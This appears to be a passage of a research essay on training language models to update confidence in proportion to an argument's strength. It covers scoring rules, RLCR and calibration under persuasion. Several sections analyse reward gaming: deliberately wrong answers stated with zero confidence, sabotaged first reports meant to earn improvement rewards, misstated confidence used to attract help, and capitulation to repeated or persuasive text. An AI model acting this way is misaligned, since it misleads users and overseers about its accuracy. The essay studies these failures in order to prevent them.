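Kumaran and colleagues could say how much their models should have changed their confidence because they had invented the adviser and set its accuracy. A real user who writes "that can't be right, the treaty came a year later" doesn't supply an accuracy figure. Anyone who wants to reward a model for changing its confidence by the right amount needs either an estimate of the argument's strength or a training method that doesn't require one.

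### An objection with a ratio of one quarter

Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions of some type. A critic can raise a certain kind of objection, such as a date that conflicts with the answer, against 15% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the critic can raise the objection against 120 of the 800 right answers and 120 of the 200 wrong ones, so when the objection comes up, the answer is right half the time.

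posterior odds = 4 × (0.15 / 0.60) = 4 × 1/4 = 1

The objection has an evidential weight of −1.39 and should lower the model's probability from 0.80 to 0.50. An empty challenge has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 0.80.

In the same counts, the answer is right in 680 (89%) of the remaining 760 cases, where a critic looks for the objection and can't make it. A model that drops to 0.50 when it hears the objection should therefore rise to 0.89 when it learns that a competent critic found no such conflict.

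These figures assume that the critic raises the objection whenever it is available and never otherwise, which is often untrue of real users.

### Where the weight can come from

| Source of the weight | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy of the source | A trustworthy accuracy figure for similar questions | Gives good and bad arguments from one source the same weight |
| Simulated task | A full probability model of the task | The weight may not carry over to ordinary prose |
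| The model's own likelihood estimates | Extra questions to the model, or access to its token probabilities | The estimates can share the model's mistakes |
| Frequencies in a dataset | Known answers and realistic challenges | Small counts, and distortion from how the arguments were collected |
| Ratings by people or a judge model | A question that raters can answer consistently | Raters disagree, and may rate persuasiveness instead |
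| No explicit weight | Outcomes for many challenged answers | Learns the habits of whatever challenges it is trained on |

With more than two options, a source's stated accuracy isn't enough to determine the ratio. In the formula that Kawada and Kellis derive, an answer gains less from being named if the source often names it when it is wrong. With four options and a 70% accurate source whose errors are spread evenly, naming an option multiplies its odds against the model's answer by 7. The factor falls to 2.6 if the option is a popular misconception that accounts for 90% of the source's errors. Accuracy also leaves out the content of the argument. Hahn, Harris and Corner point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional approaches to evaluating arguments instead leave out the source's reliability, which a Bayesian account can include.

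In simulated tasks, an argument's weight can be calculated exactly. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) works with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with a probability for each one given those that influence it. It defines an argument's strength as the log odds it would produce in someone who started out indifferent. In one example, an argument brings the probability of the conclusion to 0.95, a strength of 2.98. An equally strong objection would lower the model's probability in the worked example from 0.80 to 0.17. But this figure is exact only for the network, and a model that reads a prose version may reasonably judge the evidence to be stronger or weaker.

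A researcher can instead ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the answer were right and if it were wrong, as Atwell and colleagues did to build a reference posterior. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses an easier judgement, in which the model rates how typical a text would be under each possible outcome. Because these ratings are only proxies for likelihoods, the method can shrink each log ratio by multiplying it by a coefficient below 1. A coefficient of 0.5 would change the ratio from 1/4 to 1/2 and the posterior from 0.50 to 0.67. The researchers chose their coefficient on the sample they were analysing, so it may work less well on new cases.

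*Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores a text by subtracting the log probability a model assigns to it under a "false" condition from the log probability under a "true" one, so the model doesn't have to give a rating. By default, it also normalises the score for length, which makes long and short texts comparable but changes the scale. A 50-token argument with a total weight of −1.39 would score about −0.03 per token. Whether the weight comes from a rating or from log probabilities, a model that is wrong about the question may misjudge the argument for the same reason.

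Counting avoids relying on the model's judgment, but it takes a lot of data. If a researcher estimated the 15% and the 60% from 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1/8 to 1/2, and the posterior could be anything from 0.33 to 0.67. Defining the kind of argument more narrowly leaves even fewer cases to count.

The way researchers collect arguments can distort the estimate more than a small sample does. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) kept 1,236 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, and had it write persuasive messages for the wrong answers. This suits a test of resistance to misinformation, but every objection in such a dataset is to a right answer, so counting how often the challenged answers were right would make any objection look like proof that the answer is right.

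The remaining option is to train on outcomes without assigning weights. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 experimental results, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a reward of 1 minus the Brier score of its stated probability. They did not tell the model how much weight to give each result, but they could measure the weight it gave as the shift in its log odds. To check these weights, they grouped shifts of similar size and measured how much the odds of the hypothesis being true differed between groups. A slope of 1 between the model's shifts and the measured differences means that the shifts are the right size on average.

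Before training, when the model answered without reasoning first, the slope was 0.13, so its shifts were about eight times too large. At that slope, a model that fell from 0.80 to 0.50 should have stopped at about 0.77. After training, the slope was 0.89. A version trained as a classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41, so accurate final probabilities don't guarantee shifts of the right size. When the researchers left one field of biology out of the classifier's training, its probabilities in that field stayed on roughly the right scale, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. The evidence consisted of structured summaries, and Igoe and colleagues name free text as a next step.

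### How well raters agree

In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) gathered 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics and had ten people judge each one. They asked whether each rater would recommend that a friend use the argument as it stood in a speech, regardless of the rater's own opinion. They didn't ask for scores because raters would probably have used different scales. Raters barely agreed about quality, with a mean kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa was 0.83 for which side each argument supported, so careless reading doesn't explain that disagreement.

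Pooled ratings were more useful. Gretz and colleagues combined the ten judgments of each argument into a score from 0 to 1, giving reliable raters more influence, and then had annotators choose the better of two arguments. After pairs that split the annotators were excluded, the argument with the higher score was also the annotators' choice in 66% of pairs with scores within 0.25 of each other, and in 90% of pairs with scores 0.50 to 0.75 apart. Ten raters can therefore separate a strong argument from a poor one, but they are much less reliable when two arguments are similar in quality.

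Legal training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments on difficult appeal cases, with both arguments in a pair on the same side. The graduates agreed on which argument was more likely to persuade a judge in 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Two research assistants also counted the separate arguments in 50 legal submissions, and their counts matched for only one submission. This is a difficulty for any method that adds up the weights of arguments, because the arguments have to be counted first.

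Judge models agree with each other more than people do, but that doesn't make their ratings right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models rating the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning reached 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, while three people reached 0.09. Yet each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. The 0.09 understates how much the people agreed, because nearly all the ratings were near the top of the scale, where chance-corrected measures give little credit for agreement.

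*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and say which replies changed it. Eight models predicted which replies had changed the poster's opinion. Their agreement with the posters, corrected for chance, ranged from a kappa of 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed considerably more with one another.

All these studies measured quality or persuasiveness, but an argument can be well made and persuasive without being good evidence. An annotator gave a sample of the messages from Huang and colleagues an average rating of 4.38 out of 5, although GPT-4o had written them to promote wrong answers. It would be more useful to ask raters how much more often they would expect to see the argument if the disputed answer were wrong than if it were right.

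It is unclear whether people could answer that consistently. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, cites a correlation of about 0.70 between different people's probability estimates for everyday inferences. But Jhang also cites a pilot study in which people found it so hard to agree on probabilities that the researchers switched to comparing pairs. Jhang's own data record only whether a new sentence should raise or lower a probability, and Jhang makes no claim about how far.

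### Repetition and shared evidence

Repeating an argument adds no new evidence. Once a user has mentioned the conflicting date, they are equally likely to mention it again whether the answer is right or wrong, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that counted it as new evidence each time would go from 0.80 to 0.50, then to 0.20, then to 0.06.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested this with news reports about invented people, so the models had little other evidence to use. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 6% of false claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies credited to different outlets. For phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 21% and 90%. When all three copies were credited to one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so the variety of outlet names mattered as well as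 the repetition. This may explain why Kawada and Kellis, who repeated a message from the same source, found that models largely discount an identical repeat.

A note explaining that the copies were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies of a report are only as much evidence as one, yet the model accepted 64% of the false claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. Part of this gap comes from forcing a choice between true and false. When the researchers also allowed "Unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% after one report and still none with the note. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition could override models' preferences between sources. Instructions to consider credibility and repetition weakened this effect, but among the Llama models, only the largest returned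 to its original preferences.

Different arguments can also share evidence. Two independent objections, each with a ratio of 1/4, would lower the model's probability from 0.80 to 0.20. But suppose both rest on the same article, and when the first is available, the second is also available in 80% of cases where the answer is right and 90% of cases where it is wrong. The second objection then has a ratio of 0.89, and the model should end at 0.47, slightly below the 0.50 it reached after the first.

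### What the speaker adds

A user who writes "I disagree" without giving a reason still provides evidence if users dispute wrong answers more often than right ones. If they dispute 30% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, the ratio is 2/3, and the model should lower its confidence from 0.80 to 0.73. If the user then gives a reason, multiplying the ratio for the disagreement by the ratio for the reason would usually be a mistake. A user who disagreed because of the conflicting date has supplied one piece of evidence, and multiplying 2/3 by 1/4 counts part of it twice.

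Information should also count for less when it comes from someone who may be mistaken. Jhang gave models a new sentence that began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the second wording moved the models' probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points less. In several set-ups it also made the probabilities move in the wrong direction more often, which a simple discount for unreliability doesn't explain.

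Some people would argue against the answer whether it was right or wrong. Suppose there are five independent kinds of objection, each available in 15% of right cases and 60% of wrong ones, and a persuader presents one whenever at least one is available. That happens in 56% of right cases and 99% of wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 0.56, compared with 0.25 for a single kind of objection, so the model should lower its probability from 0.80 to 0.69. If the persuader can also invent an objection when none is available, and the model can't tell the difference, the ratio is 1 and the model should stay at 0.80.

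Speakers with a motive to persuade can still be informative. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) draws on the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing what to disclose, even if the receiver fully anticipates the sender's motives. People also seem to make some allowance for motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian model of people reasoning about the adviser's mind best described how they use advice.

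### Flawed arguments and familiar ones

A flawed argument should move a model little even when its conclusion is true. Suppose a model has 0.80 confidence in a wrong answer, and a user disputes it with a calculation that contains a slip. The user could have made the same slip when disputing a right answer, so the likelihood ratio is near 1 and the model's confidence should stay near 0.80.

An argument's form doesn't reveal whether it is flawed. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, argue that textbook fallacies, such as arguing from ignorance, can be strong or weak depending on their content. "Nobody has found a side effect" is good evidence of safety after fifty large trials and poor evidence after a single small one. An argument's strength also depends on who makes it. If a capable persuader who would have used a conflicting date offers only a botched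 calculation, there is probably no such date, and the model's confidence should rise towards 0.89.

The ratio of 1/4 also assumes that the model's 0.80 doesn't already reflect the objection. A model that has already lowered its confidence to 0.50 because of the date learns nothing when the user points it out. Stated confidence doesn't show what a model has already taken into account. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) examines a numerical version of this problem, with old records of 16 or 64 observations followed by 16 new ones. A success rate of 75% could come from 12 successes in 16 trials or from 48 in 64. If four of the 16 new trials succeed, the overall rate falls to 50% in the first case and 65% in the second. When models reasoned in writing, they wrote down the old counts and weighted them correctly.

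Arguments have no such counts, but before sending an objection, a researcher can search the model's written reasoning for it. Models may have trouble with unfamiliar objections. Chen and colleagues found that replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's were more likely to change people's views, but the models judged them less likely to do so. New vocabulary is only a rough sign of a new argument, though, and can also mean that a reply is off topic.

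### Does a free-text argument have a likelihood ratio?

One could object that the ratio of 1/4 applies to a category of argument, not to a particular message. The exact wording of a message is extremely improbable whether the answer is right or wrong, and different ways of categorising the message give different ratios. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) treats the ratio as a person's own sense of how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule requires only that the ratio be consistent with that person's prior and posterior, so two people can assign different ratios to the same argument and both be coherent.

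Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A normative theory of argument strength*, respond to criticisms of this general kind and defend probability as a standard for judging arguments. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) also measures an argument's strength by how far it rationally changes a belief, and treats the likelihood ratio as a useful measure of relevance. An irrelevant remark is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is 1. This is a good reason to think about arguments in terms of likelihood ratios, but it doesn't determine the ratio for a particular argument.

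The ratio does depend on the category. In the worked example, the objection comes up in 240 cases. Suppose that in 60 of them the critic names a source for the date, 20 times against a right answer and 40 times against a wrong one. The posterior probability that the answer is right is then 0.33 for objections with a source and 0.56 for the other 180, instead of 0.50 for all of them. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated, and neither is uniquely correct for a given message, but the finer set has a lower, and therefore better, expected Brier score (0.241 against 0.250). Training on outcomes can therefore favour distinctions that help predict whether the answer is right, without anyone having to decide which category is the true one.

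Ranking arguments by strength requires less agreement than scoring them. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared judge models with experts on 1,600 summaries. Across criteria, the models matched the experts' ordering about equally well, but their agreement on the scores themselves ranged from positive to negative. Summaries aren't arguments, but a judge might likewise rank objections usefully even if its scores were inaccurate.

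A ranking alone can't show whether a model moves far enough. A model that lowers its log odds by 0.1 for a weak objection and 0.2 for a strong one ranks them correctly but may still move much too little. A researcher could estimate the right amount from outcomes by sorting objections into bands by strength and counting how often the disputed answer was right in each band. If the model is right 80% of the time overall but only 50% of the time in the strongest band, objections in that band have a combined weight of −1.39 in log odds, even though nobody assigned a ratio to any single message. This works only for questions with checkable answers.

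## Rewarding the probability stated after the challenge

When questions have checkable answers, a trainer doesn't need argument weights. The model answers, someone disputes the answer, and the model states the probability that its original answer is right. A proper scoring rule then scores that probability against the answer key. Over many cases, the model scores best by stating the probability that a proportional update would produce, so the trainer doesn't have to specify how far the model should move.

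### Why the best report is the posterior

Let x stand for everything the model has in front of it when it reports: the question, its own answer and the challenge. Let p(x) be the fraction of such cases in which the answer is right, and q(x) the probability the model states. The earlier proof for the Brier score applies to each kind of case, and averaging over all of them gives

expected score = average of [q(x) − p(x)]² + average of p(x)[1 − p(x)]

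The model has no control over the second average. The first is smallest, at zero, only when q(x) equals p(x) for every x. Since x includes the challenge, p(x) is the posterior, and by Bayes' rule

log odds of p(x) = log odds before the challenge + evidential weight of the challenge

After the challenge, a model with the best possible score therefore states the probability that its evidence supports. If its first stated probability was also accurate, it has adjusted its confidence in proportion to the counterargument.

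That condition matters because when the first report is inaccurate, as with the overconfident model earlier, the shift that scores best isn't proportional to the counterargument's strength. Rewarding only the second report does nothing to keep the first one accurate. Scoring both reports against the answer key solves this, because each report then scores best at its own accurate value, and the difference between those values is the evidential weight.

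Igoe and colleagues provide the closest experimental support. Training on a Brier-based reward brought their model's shifts in confidence close to the right size and made them nearly additive. The joint weight of a supporting result and a refuting one should equal the sum of their separate weights, and the discrepancy fell from 1.74 in log odds before training to less than 0.23 after it. In their experiment, though, nobody disputed an answer the model had given.

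### Three responses to the same challenges

The model from the earlier example is right on 80% of questions. Half of the challenges it receives are strong objections with a ratio of 1/4, and in those cases the answer is right 50% of the time. The other half are empty, and the answer is right 80% of the time. The table compares three ways of responding. The last column applies when there are two possible answers and the model gives the one it thinks is more likely.

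| Response | Brier score, strong objections | Brier score, empty challenges | Average Brier score | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drop to 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Always stay at 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 65% |
| Update in proportion, to 0.50 or 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.205 | 65% |

Rewarding only the final answer would penalize the model that always lowers its confidence, but it can't distinguish the proportional model from the one that ignores every argument. At a confidence of 0.50, the proportional model can keep its answer or switch, and either choice is right half the time, so both models earn the same reward.

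A derivation by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, helps to explain what the final-answer reward misses. Imagine users who each rely on an answer only if the model's confidence is at least some threshold t. The model earns 1 when a user relies on a right answer, −1 when a user relies on a wrong one, and 2t − 1 when the user ignores the answer. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

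reward = 2qa − q² = a − (q − a)²

where q is the stated probability and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is a point for correctness minus the Brier score. After a strong objection, the model that stays at 0.80 and the one that drops to 0.50 have different effects only on users with thresholds between those two values. If the model stays at 0.80, these users rely on an answer that is no better than a coin flip. Averaged over all users, this costs 0.09, which is exactly the gap between 0.34 and 0.25 in the table.

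Wu and colleagues first tried putting a single threshold in each prompt and rewarding the model for answering or abstaining accordingly. The model's refusals barely changed with the threshold, so having it state a probability was more promising.

### When a justified update turns out wrong

In a single case, outcome scoring is unfair to a model that lowers its confidence in response to a good argument when its original answer was right. A model that moves from 0.80 to 0.50 on a right answer receives a penalty of 0.25, while one that stays at 0.80 receives 0.04.

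But when the answer was wrong, the model that updated scores 0.25 and the one that did not scores 0.64, so updating improved the score by 0.39. After this objection, the answer is right as often as it is wrong, and updating improves the score by 0.09 on average. Individual results fall 0.30 above or below that average, so it takes about 45 strong objections for the average gain to exceed two standard errors.

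This is how outcome scoring meets the condition set by Shapira and colleagues, that whether an update was warranted depends on the support available at the time. It meets this condition only on average, not in any individual case.

The averaging can also fail inside the training algorithm. Suppose a trainer uses GRPO and samples several reports on the same disputed answer, some of 0.80 and some of 0.50. If the answer was right, a report of 0.80 gets 0.21 more reward than one of 0.50, and if it was wrong, it gets 0.39 less. When right and wrong answers are equally common, the larger difference should move the model towards 0.50. But GRPO normally divides each response's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which makes the two differences equal. The updates then cancel on average, and training doesn't favour 0.50.

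Damani and colleagues left out that division and suggested that doing so might help with extreme miscalibration. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also left it out in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Leaving it out seems close to essential for disputed answers.

Repeating the same questions during training is another risk, because a model that has memorized which answers are right can ignore the argument and report 0 or 1. Doing so scores very well in training but teaches the model nothing about new questions.

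### Calibrated without reading the argument

Across the two kinds of challenge in the example, the original answer is right 65% of the time, so a model that gave a probability of 0.65 after every challenge would be perfectly calibrated. But it would lower its confidence too much after empty challenges, from 0.80 to 0.65, and too little after strong objections, to 0.65 instead of 0.50.

Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual measure of calibration, would not detect this. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The model that always gives 0.65 and the model that updates in proportion both have an ECE of zero. For this reason, *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.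 Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

The Brier score does penalize the constant report, which averages 0.2275 against 0.205 for proportional updating. The difference of 0.0225 is the variance of the correct posteriors, since 0.80 and 0.50 each lie 0.15 from their mean. In general, a model that always states the average success rate scores worse than proportional updating by the variance of the correct posteriors across cases.

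The penalty is small. A model that starts by always saying 0.80 can improve its score by at most 0.045. It can get half of that by learning to say 0.65 after every challenge, and only the other half requires it to read the argument. Early gains in reward may therefore come from learning how often challenged answers are right, which depends on which answers the trainer chose to challenge.

### Adding a reward for being right

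So far the disputed answer has been held fixed. If the model also chooses the answer and is rewarded only for calibration, it can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only a calibration reward, its accuracy fell to zero.

Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), prevents this by adding a point for correctness. The resulting reward, a − (q − a)², is the same as the one from averaging over users' thresholds.

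If an answer has probability p of being right, the best report is still q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports that probability.

The same trick fails with the logarithmic score. The table shows the expected reward for an honest report under three schemes.

| Probability that the answer is right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus logarithmic score | Brier score alone, as a penalty |
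|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that to prevent this, the reward for correctness must be at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p, where S(p, 1) is the penalty for stating p when the answer is right and S(p, 0) is the penalty when it is wrong. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite reward for correctness is enough.

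Challenges make this problem worse because a good objection lowers the model's probability into the range where sabotaging its answer earns a higher score. Under the logarithmic scheme, a model that reaches 0.50 after a strong objection would score better by replacing its answer with nonsense and stating zero confidence in it. Always scoring the original answer prevents this, although the model could still give a bad answer at the start.

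Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The comparison below is between this model and one trained only for correctness.

| Test questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
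|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets, average | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA the AUROC also rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so RLCR taught the model more than its average success rate. The reward accounted for most of the improvement in calibration. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its own uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis. When the RLCR model gave several competing answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidence in them added up to roughly 1, as it should for mutually exclusive answers. On unfamiliar datasets the total was often above 1, though closer to 1 than the correctness-only model's total.

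Damani and colleagues built a small guessing task to provoke the sabotage strategy, with five options and at most five past draws to learn from. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the model trained with RLCR reached 34% accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't adopt this strategy and got 59.5% of answers right.

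Tan and colleagues found more damage when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. Adding the logarithmic score to the correctness reward cut accuracy on hard questions from 21% to 2%, and on easy ones from 63% to 20%. Doubling the Brier penalty, which makes sabotage earn a higher reward when the chance of answering correctly is below 50%, cut accuracy on hard questions to 10%. On one set of mathematics problems, both rewards cut accuracy almost to zero. The difference in model size may explain part of the disagreement with Damani and colleagues. Another difference is that Damani and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that still had their relevant paragraphs, where sabotage is least likely to increase the reward.

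Limiting a logarithmic score can stop it from rewarding sabotage. Tan and colleagues multiplied the score by about 0.19 and found no sabotage. In theory, the scaled score still rewards sabotage when the chance of success is below 1 in 203, so they also suggest keeping stated confidence away from 0 and 1.

Their paper also shows that safe rewards can differ in which mistakes they penalize more. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. After the strong objection, where 0.50 is correct, the penalty is 0.09 for either staying at 0.80 or falling to 0.20. One of the alternatives that Tan and colleagues tested gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its penalty is 0.158 for staying at 0.80 but only 0.065 for falling to 0.20. A perfect learner would reach 0.50 under either reward, but real models don't, and in most of their experiments, rewards that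 penalized overconfidence more produced less confident models. A trainer who worries more about one of the two errors could choose a reward that penalizes it more, but this would make the other error more likely.

### Fixing the answer first

Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid sabotage differently. The model first writes its answer, which becomes part of the prompt. It then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the training adjusts only that number. Since the model can no longer change its answer to suit its score, the logarithmic score is safe to use. The reward is that score with its sign reversed, where the stated probability is the number divided by 10.

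To avoid an infinite penalty, the method treats any confidence below 0.001 as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999. A report of 10 on a wrong answer then receives a penalty of 6.9, before the method rescales all rewards to lie between −1 and 1. Clipping slightly weakens the guarantee because the reward doesn't distinguish between probabilities within a clipped range, but this hardly matters on a scale of eleven values.

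On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, this training lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%. Without further training, the ECE also fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On commonsense questions, the ECE stayed at about 0.29, but the AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Freezing the answer may make the model's confidence less reliable. In a similar approach, Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained only its uncertainty analysis and confidence. Accuracy held up at 62.0%, but the ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC 0.53, both worse than RLCR's. They suggest that the earlier training may have made the model a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers improve each other.

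*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model also state its confidence r that its reasoning is sound. It subtracts a multiple of (q − r)² from the reward for right answers and a multiple of r² for wrong ones. On datasets unlike the training data, Qwen3-8B reached an ECE of 0.17 with this method, compared with 0.22 with RLCR, and was slightly more accurate.

However, the extra terms make the reward improper. If both multiples were 1, a model would earn the most on average by stating 0.69 for an answer with a true probability of 0.80, and 0.40 for one with a true probability of 0.50. This bias towards caution may help models that are overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but in training on challenges it would distort both the starting point and the shift, which would be about −1.20 in log-odds instead of the warranted −1.39. Smaller multiples would cause less distortion.

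Stated confidence can be scored without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* uses a version of the Brier score as a fine-tuning loss, proves that this loss is proper, and does not require a target confidence for each example.

All of these experiments asked for confidence straight after the answer, with no challenge in between. *Rewarding Doubt* would be the easiest to adapt, because its prompt already contains a fixed question and answer, and a trainer would only have to add the challenge. These results can't show whether a model would then learn to weigh arguments or just learn the average success rate.

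### Calibration under persuasion

*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which a user pushes back. Its measure, ECE@T, is the ordinary ECE computed separately for each turn T. Averaging over whole conversations could hide miscalibration, because underconfidence at one turn can offset overconfidence at another.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions from three datasets and replied to each answer with a randomly chosen persuasive message. They measured confidence as the average probability of the words in the model's current answer.

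| Dataset | ECE, first answer | ECE, after persuasion | ECE after persuasion, with their remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.023 |
| SciQ | 0.073 | 0.216 | 0.064 |
| Natural Questions | 0.241 | 0.350 | 0.061 |

The model was overconfident after persuasion, and it changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. It changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose.

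The persuasive text itself seems to inflate the answer's probability. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the probability of the second-turn answers from the question alone, without the conversation, the ECE was only about 0.08. After reading an argument for an answer, a model assigns higher probability to the words of that answer, whether or not the argument was good.

Their remedy, MTCal, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. They couldn't train directly on ECE@T because sorting answers into bins has no useful gradient, so they group the answers at each turn by the model's original confidence, compute each group's accuracy, and train the network to predict that accuracy with a squared error loss. A network trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other two datasets.

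Because the targets are group averages, MTCal can become well calibrated without learning much about individual answers. On TriviaQA, its Brier score across all turns was 0.200, compared with 0.222 for the word probabilities, a much smaller improvement than in ECE.

MTCal also doesn't teach proportional updating. The messages were random, regardless of whether the answer was right, so their likelihood ratio was about 1 and confidence in the original answer should not have changed. MTCal instead measures confidence in the current answer. When the model drops a right answer for no reason, MTCal can accurately assign a low probability to the new answer, which is useful, but the model has still capitulated.

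Zhang and colleagues address the capitulation with a decoding method called ConfChat. At each step, it scores the most likely next words by combining their probability with MTCal's confidence, then adds the scores those words received in the model's first answer. This kept accuracy fairly stable over several rounds of persuasion. But the added score doesn't depend on how good the user's argument is, so a user with a real correction would have to overcome it too. The experiments tested only persuasion, so they don't show how much the method hinders real corrections.

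### Rewards that a model can game over two turns

Rewarding improvement, measured as the fall in Brier score between the first report and the second, encourages the model to make a deliberately bad first report. Suppose the model correctly estimates that its answer has a 0.80 chance of being right, and the challenge contains no useful evidence. If it reports 0.80 both times, its expected Brier score is 0.16 each time and its reward is 0. If it reports 0 and then 0.80, its expected score falls from 0.80 to 0.16, so its expected reward is 0.64 even though it learned nothing from the challenge. Rewarding corrected answers has the same flaw, because a model can make a mistake on purpose and then fix it.

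Scoring each report separately against the answer key and adding the two penalties removes the incentive to give a bad first report, because a bad first report then only increases the total penalty. Alternatively, the trainer can take the first answer and its probability from a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained can't influence that first score, so subtracting it doesn't change which second report is best. However, the frozen copy's report goes out of date if training also makes the model better at answering.

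Improvement is still worth measuring, as long as training doesn't reward it, because it can show whether a model became more accurate or only more confident. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracks the successive probabilities of AI agents as they research questions about future events. Between the first forecast and the last, one agent's average Brier score on a set of 229 questions improved from 0.200 to 0.160. Another agent's confidence on the same questions rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

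Separate scoring doesn't remove every incentive to misreport. If the challenges depend on the model's stated confidence, the model can misstate its first confidence to attract useful challenges. Suppose a competent critic checks for the conflicting date only when the model's stated confidence is below 0.70. As in the earlier example, the critic finds a conflict 24% of the time, which should move the model to 0.50, and finds none 76% of the time, which should move it to 0.89. The expected Brier score of the second report is 0.132 with the check and 0.160 without it. A model that believes 0.80 can get the check by saying 0.69. This worsens its expected first score by 0.012 but improves its expected second score by 0.028, so the dishonest report scores better overall.

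Asking for help when unsure is sensible, and a model should probably be able to do it, but it shouldn't have to misstate a probability to get help. The trainer can prevent this by choosing the challenge before seeing the model's confidence, or by using the second report's score to train only that report, so that the first report isn't rewarded for the challenge it attracts.

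## Rewarding the size of the shift against a target

Outcome scoring leaves the size of the right shift implicit. A trainer who has an estimate of an argument's weight can reward the shift directly. The simplest way is to penalize the squared gap between the shift the model made and the shift the argument warrants:

penalty = [(log odds after − log odds before) − evidential weight]²

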